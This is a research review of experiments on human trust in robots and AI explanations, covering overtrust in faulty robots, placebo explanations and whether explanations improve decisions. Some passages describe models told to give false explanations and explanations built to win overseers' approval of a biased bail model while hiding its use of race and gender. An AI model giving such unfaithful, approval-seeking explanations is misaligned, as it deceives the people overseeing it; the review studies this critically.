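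Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, changed a robot's apparent purpose without changing its abilities. They parked the small wheeled robot outside locked student dormitories at Harvard, where signs warned residents not to let strangers in, and had it ask passersby to open the door. Three of 16 people who were alone let it in. When the robot carried a box of cookies with the logo of an invented delivery company and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 did.

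Trust here concerned the robot's intentions more than its skill. Disguise was not the only influence, since groups admitted the plain robot 10 times out of 14. Seven of the eight individuals and six of the seven groups who mentioned that the robot might be carrying a bomb still let it in. They can hardly have been sure it was safe, so helping the robot is poor evidence of what people believed about it.

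### Following a robot that has just failed

An experiment at the University of Hertfordshire found a more systematic mismatch between how people rated a robot and how they behaved toward it. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people, one at a time, to a supposed lunch at a friend's house. The friend was out, and a household robot received them. For some participants the robot worked properly. For others it carried out the wrong selections and moved in the wrong direction. It then made four strange requests: to throw away a pile of unopened letters, to pour orange juice into a plant, to pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe, and to log in with a password it supplied.

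People rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy, but they did not differ from the other group in their willingness to do what it asked. With only 40 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a fall in compliance from, say, 90% to 60%. Compliance did depend on the kind of request, including whether its effects could be undone.

*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), a second paper by the same group, examines the reasons participants gave. Of the 40, 26 said in some form that they had simply followed instructions, and eight said they had complied because it was an experiment. Eight is probably an undercount, since the researchers did not ask about this reason directly. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the person who had programmed it. They may have been obeying the researchers, in which case their behavior is little evidence of how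 they would treat a robot at home.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a mock fire at Georgia Tech. A robot led people to a meeting room, then the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot waited outside, lit up, and pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door people had come in through. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, although it had just led half of them badly on the way to the meeting room.

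Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the further trials, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. In some, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, but people mostly still followed it. They began to question its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and some still obeyed when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

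This is nearly the experiment that Jacovi, Miller and colleagues proposed, in which the experimenter changes a system's competence and sees whether trust changes with it. By that test, the participants' reliance was largely unwarranted. But it isn't clear why they relied on the robot. According to Booth and colleagues, several participants mentioned the illuminated sign on the robot that read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT". Nobody ran the same evacuation without the sign, so its effect is unknown. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, such as that the participants knew they were in no danger, were being polite, or thought following the robot was part of the task.

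People don't always follow a robot in an emergency, either. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated a similar emergency on a computer, with a robot that had already taken people on a pointless detour. In this version, a crowd ran the other way during the emergency. Only about 12% of people followed a robot that gave no message, a figure that Nayyar and colleagues took from an earlier experiment with the same setup.

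In the new experiment, 22% followed a robot that only asked them to, and 44% followed one that added "because I know the closest exit". The two groups differed only in the message, and the difference in results is statistically significant. Both exits in the simulation were equally far away, so the robot's claim gave people no real advantage, and they could not check it in time. A long message about the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building persuaded no more people than the short one (39% and 42%) and delayed their exit by about seven seconds.

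In the simulated evacuation 12% of people obeyed the robot, and in the physical one everybody did. The two evacuations differ in too many ways to say why. The crowd is one obvious possible cause. Another is the screen, because a person at a computer is under less pressure than one standing in a smoky corridor.

### Explanations over time and after failures

Most of these experiments record a person's first few minutes with a robot, when the person has little experience of it to weigh against an explanation. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) followed people over repeated trials. Participants supervised a moving robot while doing a separate task, and some first received an explanation of how the robot would behave. Rosenthal and Carter measured reliance by how much attention participants gave to the separate task, since a supervisor who trusts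 the robot can look away from it.

In the first trials, people who had the explanation concentrated more on their own task, at the risk of neglecting the robot. After several trials, both groups relied on the robot equally. A reassuring explanation may therefore matter most at the start, before people have seen much of the system's work. This is encouraging for routine jobs with visible results, but less so where failures are rare or hard to see, because the overseer would then learn very little from more trials.

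The explanation changed participants' behavior, but this change did not appear in their survey answers. If Rosenthal and Carter had relied on questionnaires, as Edmonds and colleagues did, they would have missed this effect. Salem and colleagues, by contrast, found a difference in ratings but none in compliance.

Explanations can also raise trust in a robot that always fails, and for a fairly good reason. In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues showed 186 people three videos of a robot that was supposed to fetch a screw and put it in a tray. It failed every time because the experimenter had emptied the screw bin, moved it, or put the tray out of reach. In one video, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In another, it named the step that had failed. In the third, it used built-in checks to detect the problem and said what was wrong before attempting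 the step.

Average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.66 with the bare announcement, 4.08 when the robot named the failed step and 4.47 when it gave the cause in advance. All three differences were significant. Understanding also improved. When the tray was out of reach, 33% of people identified the right cause after the bare announcement, 39% after hearing which step had failed and 81% after hearing the cause. When the bin was empty, the figures were 24%, 38% and 63%.

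Whether the extra trust was deserved depends on what people were trusting the robot to do. It was equally useless at fetching screws in every video, but it was a better partner for a human worker when it could identify its own problem, because the worker would then know whether to refill the bin or move the tray. The scale that LeMasurier and colleagues used doesn't separate these two kinds of trust, since it averages ratings of predictability, reliability, competence and overall trust. Adding the checks also changed the robot itself as well as its display, so the part that won trust did some of the work.

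### How much performance matters by comparison

The broader literature shows that people care how well a robot performs, although experiments with staged failures and costumes could give the opposite impression. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled 69 correlations from 10 studies and 47 experimental effects from 11. They sorted the influences on trust into characteristics of the person, the robot and the surroundings, and divided the robot's characteristics into performance and other attributes, such as appearance and personality. The robot's characteristics contributed most to trust, and the surroundings contributed moderately.

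The average correlation was 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in trust. The average experimental effect was 0.71 standard deviations, so a typical person in the more favorable condition trusts the robot more than about 76% of people in the other condition do.

Displays and manner can have effects of a similar size. In standard deviations calculated from the published figures, the plan panel in the bottle experiment raised trust by about 0.6. Trust was about 0.5 higher for the robot that talked and apologized than for the silent one that made the same mistake, and explaining the cause of a failure in advance raised trust by about 0.7 compared with only announcing it. These are single experiments, some of them small, and such experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Even so, they make it hard to treat displays as a minor influence compared with performance.

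Later reviews have continued to consider performance. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021) expanded the 2011 analysis with newer findings. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human-robot interaction* (2024) suggests that research on building trust should focus on improving robots' performance in situations where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. This advice assumes users will eventually be able to see the improvement.

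In experiments on performance, researchers usually make the difference between good and bad performance easy to see, for example by having the robot drive in a figure eight or drop an egg. An average over such experiments shows that people respond to failures they notice, but not whether they can work out which component prevents those failures. An ordinary demonstration may not give them enough information to do so. Someone who watched the robot open only the bottle without a lock, where the planner did slightly better than the touch model, would have seen nothing to suggest that touch would matter more on the pinch lock.

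## Experiments with empty, random or false explanations

An explanation can raise trust through what it tells people or merely by being there. To separate these effects, experimenters give one group a real explanation, another a placebo explanation that contains no information, and a third no explanation. The difference in trust between the placebo group and the group with no explanation is the effect of having any explanation. The difference between the real and placebo groups is the effect of the content, so if those two groups trust the system equally, the content did not add to their trust.

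The design needs all three groups because, if neither the real explanation nor the placebo raises trust, a tie between them is no evidence of why people trust explanations.

### Empty reasons at a copying machine

The idea comes from an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

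| Reason given | Agreed to a small favor | Agreed to a big favor | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 | 24% of 25 | 37.5% |
| Empty | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 | 50% |
| Real | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 | 62.5% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a small request without thinking about its content, but consider the content when the favor is more inconvenient.

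In the famous part of this result, 14 of 15 people agreed after an empty reason and 9 of 15 after none, a difference of five people. An exact test of that comparison gives P = 0.08, although the researchers' planned test, which combined the empty and real reasons, was significant. One of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points overall, with a standard error of 11. He adds that popular retellings usually leave out the big favors, for which the empty reason made no difference.

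In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), the psychologist Valerie Folkes repeated the photocopier requests with different reasons. People agreed less often after "because I don't want to wait" than after "because I feel really sick", so they must have paid some attention to the reason. Neither of her two studies that made comparisons with the original requests reproduced the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Folkes's work was not an exact replication because she changed the wording, and Gelman searched for an exact replication without finding one. The photocopier study is therefore weak evidence for the effect, though it is still a good source for the experimental design.

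### Empty explanations from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues applied the design to a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. The placebo group read messages such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The group with real explanations read that the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs, and saw how certain the recommendation was.

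Two of the 10 people who got no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the 10 who got placebo explanations and all 10 who got real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests on such small groups. The difference between two and nine is unlikely to be chance, but the placebo may still have been weaker than the real explanation, since three people in the placebo group strongly agreed with the trust statement, compared with six in the real explanation group.

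The placebo also contained some information, because one message promised the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is circular, but all four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The real explanations weren't faithful, because the app was a mock-up with no working algorithm to explain. The experiment therefore compares vague text with detailed text, rather than false explanations with true ones.

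A placebo explanation did less well with teenagers in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, by Ooge, Kato and Verbert. The study involved 37 students aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a mathematics platform that recommended further exercises after each one they solved. The real explanation said that the exercise matched the student's level, predicted how many attempts it would take and showed how many attempts other students had needed. The placebo said that Wiski recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated".

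Students who saw real explanations scored higher on a combined measure of several aspects of trust than those who saw placebo explanations (P = 0.013) or no explanation (P = 0.014), and the placebo did no better than no explanation. The score included perceived transparency, which a real explanation raises almost by definition, but students who saw real explanations also rated the platform as more competent. On a single question about trusting the recommendations, the groups did not differ significantly.

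Both the real explanation and the placebo led students to accept more recommendations than no explanation did (P = 0.007 and P = 0.039). The placebo therefore seems to have increased reliance without increasing reported trust. Ooge and colleagues had only about 12 students per group and made more than 20 comparisons, so some of these results may be due to chance. In their comments, some students complained that the placebo was uninformative, while another wrote that the algorithm had recommended the exercise, "thus I trust the algorithm".

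### What equal ratings can show

Several studies have found that people rate good and bad explanations similarly, but this result is often hard to interpret. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, built an assistant that taught two chess tactics. When a player made a mistake, the assistant recommended a move. One group also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Another group saw an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once. A third group saw only the move.

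The 96 people who answered the survey were about equally satisfied whether they had received informative explanations, empty ones or none. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people, because most of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. But after the researchers excluded unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts, people who had received informative explanations scored higher on later puzzles without help than those who had received empty ones (P = 0.024).

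The same researchers ran a larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), in which 189 people learned to choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security benefits. This time they also used equivalence tests. When an ordinary test finds no significant difference, the data may still be compatible with a large one. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference above a chosen size, here half a point on a seven-point scale.

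Even with 63 people per group, the experiment established equality on only one of three ratings, satisfaction with the assistant, and only narrowly (P = 0.048). It did not establish equality on satisfaction with the practice session or the perceived power of the explanations. Informative explanations again led to better choices than empty ones on a later test. People who did well on the test were also more satisfied with the practice session, but they filled in the survey after the test, so they may partly have been rating their own success.

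Smaller experiments can't establish equality. With 12 people per group, a difference must be about 1.2 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is twice the effect of the plan panel in the bottle-opening experiment. The sessions were also short. The nutrition study took 10 to 15 minutes, and the students had solved only five exercises when they rated Wiski. In Rosenthal and Carter's robot experiment, the effect of an explanation on reliance faded after several trials, and the effect of a placebo might fade too.

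Equal ratings are also hard to interpret in a study of language models. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who were choosing headlines with help from AI assistants. The assistants responded in 11 styles. Some gave no explanation, some explained the suggestion, and some gave an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make false. When people rated the responses one at a time, average trust was close to 4 out of 5, with no detectable difference between styles (P = 0.60). When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the false explanations below the ordinary ones.

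Sharma and colleagues conclude that people are poor at detecting deception when they see a response on its own, as they usually do. That may be true, but people gave similar ratings to responses without any explanation, so the rating scale may have been too coarse to detect differences. Ranking is more sensitive, partly because it forces people to express even slight preferences.

The rankings also don't prove that people recognized unfaithfulness. A model told to invent a false reason may produce a less relevant one, which readers would dislike even without knowing how the model chose the headline. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody verified that the ordinary explanations were faithful. The comparison improved people's ability to tell more plausible explanations from less plausible ones.

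### When bogus explanations fail to persuade

In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that slightly fewer people followed an AI system when it gave bogus explanations. They played clips of 10 old Eurovision songs to each of 80 people, who guessed whether each song had finished first or last. Participants then saw the predictions of a supposed AI system, which was right only half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

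Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 without. Chance could easily explain this difference, and on average people in both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations thought the AI less likely to predict the next winner but reported slightly more trust on a questionnaire, with a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people in the whole study completed the questionnaire. The bogus explanations clearly failed to persuade many people, but there is little evidence that they backfired.

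The table compares placebo or bogus explanations with no explanation.

| Study | Task | Effect on ratings | Effect on following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | Choosing meals for someone else | Higher trust | More people chose the recommended salad |
| Ooge and colleagues | Choosing mathematics exercises | No clear change in trust | Students accepted more recommendations |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Learning chess tactics | No clear change in satisfaction | Not measured |
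| Spillner and colleagues | Judging songs | Slightly higher trust, on few responses | No clear change |

The results probably differ partly because some participants had their own opinion and others did not. Anyone can form an impression of a song, and Spillner and colleagues had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Few switched, which left little room for explanations to matter. People using the nutrition app saw its recommendation before choosing and had no easy way to work out which meal was best. No experiment here varied this factor alone, so this account is only a plausible guess. The choice of measure also matters, because ratings and behavior moved together in the nutrition study but not in the mathematics one.

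The kind of bad explanation probably matters too, because random highlighting can look wrong, while an empty reason gives people nothing to object to. In Papenmeier and colleagues' tweet experiment, people's behavior showed the most trust in the 76% accurate classifier when it highlighted the words that drove its decisions, and the most mistrust when it highlighted random words. Ooge and colleagues cite a similar result, in which people thought an image recognition system was less accurate when its explanations were meaningless. AI judges may be less discriminating, since in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) they were about as confident with explanations written for other cases as with the right ones.

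### Accurate predictions with misleading reasons

People can also read an explanation carefully and still be misled. In *How do I fool you?*, an early demonstration, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

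Next, they wrote three explanations, each a short list of rules that imitated the model's predictions. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
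| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation can match a model's predictions without giving the real reasons for them, because facts about people are correlated. In the paper's simplest example, two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model answers yes if x₂ ≥ 0, while the explanation's rule is to answer yes if x₁ ≥ 0. The two rules agree in every case, although they share no features. If x₁ and x₂ stopped having the same value, for example in a different population, the explanation would start to fail.

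There were only about 10 students per group, but the gap between 10% and 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is almost the opposite of a placebo effect, because the students paid close attention to the content. They rejected the model when they saw race and gender in the explanation, but they couldn't tell when an explanation had left these out. Lakkaraju and Bastani had in effect optimized the explanation for the overseers' approval, and trust rose from 9% to 88% with no change to the model. Trust here meant willingness to deploy the model, so the students may have been judging its fairness more than its accuracy.

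Being able to ask questions may help. Six other students were able to explore different explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to show how well this works, and it also requires a tool that lets users see the answer.

### Heat maps from networks that know nothing

Image classifiers are often explained with a heat map that marks the pixels supposedly responsible for a decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights, the numbers set during training, with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back. This gradually destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change.

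Some maps did change, including the simplest kind, which shows how strongly the network's score responds to a small change in each pixel. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps as before. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized their training images but were no more accurate than chance on new ones, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network.

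A third group of methods showed why judging the maps by eye is unreliable. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several layers. But the ranking of pixels, from those that counted most for the decision to those most against it, was almost uncorrelated with the original.

Adebayo and colleagues showed that a convincing heat map can owe its appearance to the image instead of the network, though they did not measure anyone's trust. If a map stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, it cannot be explaining what the network learned, at least for the images tested. But a map that changes may still be unfaithful, since a meaningless pattern calculated from the weights would change too.

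Later work partly confirmed these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the network's gradients respond to randomized weights. Gradients measure how much the output changes with each input, and Guided Backpropagation discards the negative ones. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. It tested images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed these tests, highlighting the relevant object for trained networks and producing visibly different maps for random ones. When a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it, because there is little else to highlight. The original verdict on Guided Backpropagation was therefore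 too general, but a map that highlights the only object in a picture is still little evidence that the network used it.

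## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation that raises trust may still be worth having if it helps people make better decisions. To test whether it does, researchers give some people an AI system's advice with an explanation and others the advice alone, then compare how often each group decides correctly.

Studies in which explanations improve decisions can mislead when the AI is much more accurate than the person. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tabulates recent studies of this kind, and in them the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the AI was right 87% of the time. Even an empty explanation would probably have raised those people's accuracy if it had made them agree with the AI more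 often.

### An AI no more accurate than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people in a pilot study. The three tasks needed little training: judging whether a beer review was positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people 85% to 87%. On the logic questions, the AI was right 65% of the time and people 67%. Someone who always followed the AI would do no better than working alone, and would miss the bonus, which started at 90% accuracy on the reviews. To do better, people had to work out which advice to reject.

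About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the text that supported the AI's answer. For logic questions, it was a short argument that a researcher had adapted from a test-preparation book or written in the same style.

The AI's advice made people more accurate. On beer reviews, their accuracy rose from 82% to 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference on this task, where accuracy was 88%, or on the other two.

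On beer reviews and logic questions, this tie was the net result of two opposite changes. An explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A lower criterion, with little change in discriminability, would produce this pattern. On book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on ones that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that people who noticed obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less. They conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct, which is too broad given the book review result. The comparison between correct and incorrect advice also rests on few AI errors, because everyone doing a task saw the same questions, and the AI was wrong on only 8 of 50 reviews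 and 7 of 20 logic questions.

Explanations had to improve on the confidence score, which already gave people a good idea of where to look for errors. In each set of reviews, 7 of the AI's 8 errors were among the 25 answers it was least confident about. Bansal and colleagues tried to build on this by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Since 18 of the 25 low-confidence answers were right, general suspicion of them also risked rejecting correct answers.

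People were more likely to call the AI's help useful when a researcher had written the explanations and the display adapted to the AI's confidence than when they saw only the AI's confidence score. The shares were 70% and 57% for beer reviews, 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions. Accuracy did not improve significantly on any of the three tasks.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for explanations from language models. The explanations increased people's reliance on predictions mostly when the predictions were wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change.

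### Ratings that favor the worse explanation

Many researchers avoid the expense of studying real decisions by using a proxy task, such as asking people to predict what the AI will do. Edmonds and colleagues, for example, asked people to predict the robot's next action. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether proxy tasks and trust ratings identify the explanations that help most with the real decision.

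Participants saw photographs of meals, each with a simulated AI's judgment of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was correct 75% of the time. Its judgments were explained either with photographs of four similar meals or with a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation but trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals (3.55 compared with 3.40 on a five-point scale).

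Another 102 people did the actual task, judging the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. Of these, 65 saw both kinds of explanation, and they had the opposite preference. The table gives their results, with d' and c calculated from the published averages.

| Explanation | Average trust (1–5) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meals | 3.44 | 78% | 37% | 1.10 | −0.22 |
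| Ingredient list | 3.68 | 81% | 52% | 0.83 | −0.46 |

People trusted the AI more when it explained its advice with the ingredient list, but they also followed its wrong advice more often (P = 0.01) and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. A developer who chose the explanation that people trusted more would have chosen the one with which they caught fewer errors. Each person saw only three errors with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

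Explanations improved decisions overall in this experiment. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's advice and 74% with advice and an explanation (P = 0.02). But anyone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%, so the gain from explanations could have come from people following its advice more often.

Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because people have to study the explanation in the proxy task but can ignore it when making a real decision. When they asked 11 other people to think aloud while making the real decision, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. They may have studied the explanations more closely because they had to talk about them.

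In a larger comparison of explanation types, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about short passages with advice from a virtual assistant. The assistant gave either no explanation or one of seven kinds, including decision trees, similar past cases and counterfactuals (what would have to change for the answer to be different). People rated counterfactuals, similar cases and plain-language reasons as explaining more than a table of probabilities, but explanations did not change how often people followed the assistant.

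People who rated the explanations higher also trusted the assistant more (P < 0.0001) and answered more questions correctly (P = 0.01). This doesn't show that clear explanations improve performance. As in the Social Security experiment, people gave their ratings after learning how well they had done, so their results may have influenced their ratings. The low rating for probabilities is a poor reason to leave them out, since such numbers have helped people decide when to rely on an AI.

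### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. When they saw no confidence score, they chose the AI's prediction about equally often whether it was likely to be right or not. When they saw the score, they chose the AI's prediction more often if the AI's confidence was above 80% (P < 0.001 for the change in pattern). By this measure the score calibrated their trust, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

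The reason is that people's own predictions were worse on average than the AI's, even when its confidence was low and they had good reason to doubt it. In this experiment the AI was right 75% of the time and people 65%, and the AI was ahead at every level of confidence. When a person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the AI must have been right in more than half of the disagreements at each level. When its confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so seeing the score could correct few of their decisions. The beer reviews were different because some of the reviews that the AI got wrong were easy for people.

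Calibrated trust therefore improves decisions only if the overseer knows something the AI doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants such an advantage by withholding marital status from some versions of the AI and telling participants they had done so. The extra knowledge didn't improve the final predictions, perhaps because one fact was too small an advantage.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The chart neither calibrated trust nor improved accuracy, but only nine people saw it, far too few to rule out a useful effect.

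### Pooled results

Meta-analyses can detect effects that are too small for single experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27. The effects below are in standard deviations of people's accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals.

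| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation vs. no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Advice with an explanation vs. advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. Accuracy on the beer reviews varied between people by 5 or 6 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be about half a percentage point.

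Even this small average effect may be too high, because Haag found larger effects in studies with a higher risk of bias. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant (P = 0.06). A small gain in accuracy also doesn't show that explanations help people spot errors. Haag could not adjust for how accurate each AI was, so some of the gain may come from users complying more with AIs that were more accurate than they were.

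The average also combines experiments with very different results. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. The most negative result in their sample came from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). The kind of explanation doesn't seem to account for the variation. Haag found effects of 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, differences that could be due to chance.

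### When checking is worth the effort

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiment with reviews and logic questions, account for the variation differently in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and help little if verifying takes as much work as solving the task. A marked route through a maze helps because anyone can quickly trace it and see whether it runs into a wall, even though finding the exit may take minutes. The bar chart in the income experiment doesn't let people check the answer, since someone who learns that the AI gave great weight to a man's occupation still doesn't know what he earns. On this account, a faithful description of the AI's reasoning doesn't improve decisions unless it also exposes mistakes.

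Whether people will check also depends on what they stand to gain. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability e, accepting a wrong answer costs the person L, and a check catches a share q of the errors, which the person can then correct at no further cost. If the effort of checking is worth k to the person, checking pays when

e · q · L > k

If an AI is wrong 20% of the time, an error costs $1 and a check catches 90% of errors, checking is worth 18 cents per answer. A person who would pay 30 cents to avoid the effort of checking will accept answers unchecked. Checking becomes worthwhile if an explanation makes it easy enough that the person would pay only 10 cents to avoid it, or if the cost of an error rises to $2. But if the AI is wrong only 1% of the time and an error costs $1, checking is worth less than a cent, so even the easier check isn't worthwhile. People may therefore leave a reliable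 system unchecked even when its explanations would reveal its rare errors, unless those errors would cost them a lot.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues measured overreliance as how often people agreed with an AI's wrong answers. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard, but made little difference when people could easily solve the maze themselves. Explanations that took less effort to check reduced overreliance more, and so did a larger reward for being right.

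### One effect with a boundary

The maze results are consistent with those of Bansal and colleagues. An explanation can make an answer both more convincing and easier to check, and how much it does each depends on the task. A wrong route through a maze is easy to spot. A reader has to redo much of the reasoning to find the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer to a logic question, and hardly any participants on that task reported using the explanations to check the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

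On some tasks, people can't judge the answer at all. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, distinguish these from tasks that are merely hard to solve. A maze can be hard to solve even though a solution is easy to check, while a beginner at chess can neither find the best move nor recognize it. They gave 162 people classification tasks that were hard to judge, with advice from a system that guessed at random and got half its answers wrong. Some participants also saw explanations that made each guess look justified. These people switched to the system's answer more often, were more confident in their final answers and trusted the system more.

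The meal experiment also fits, though less firmly. People in the proxy task found the ingredient lists slightly more demanding than the photographs, and people making the real decision caught fewer errors with the lists.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants using their CVs and a suitability score from an algorithm. For three applicants, the researchers set the score 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a chart of how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had affected the score. The charts for the wrong scores contained visible mistakes. For example, one chart, on the same page as the applicant's CV, counted an above-average grade strongly against the applicant.

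People could therefore check for errors with little effort, and the researchers expected the charts to help them do so. Instead, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. Those who saw them also felt they understood the algorithm better but, as in the mathematics study with placebo explanations, did not report trusting it more.

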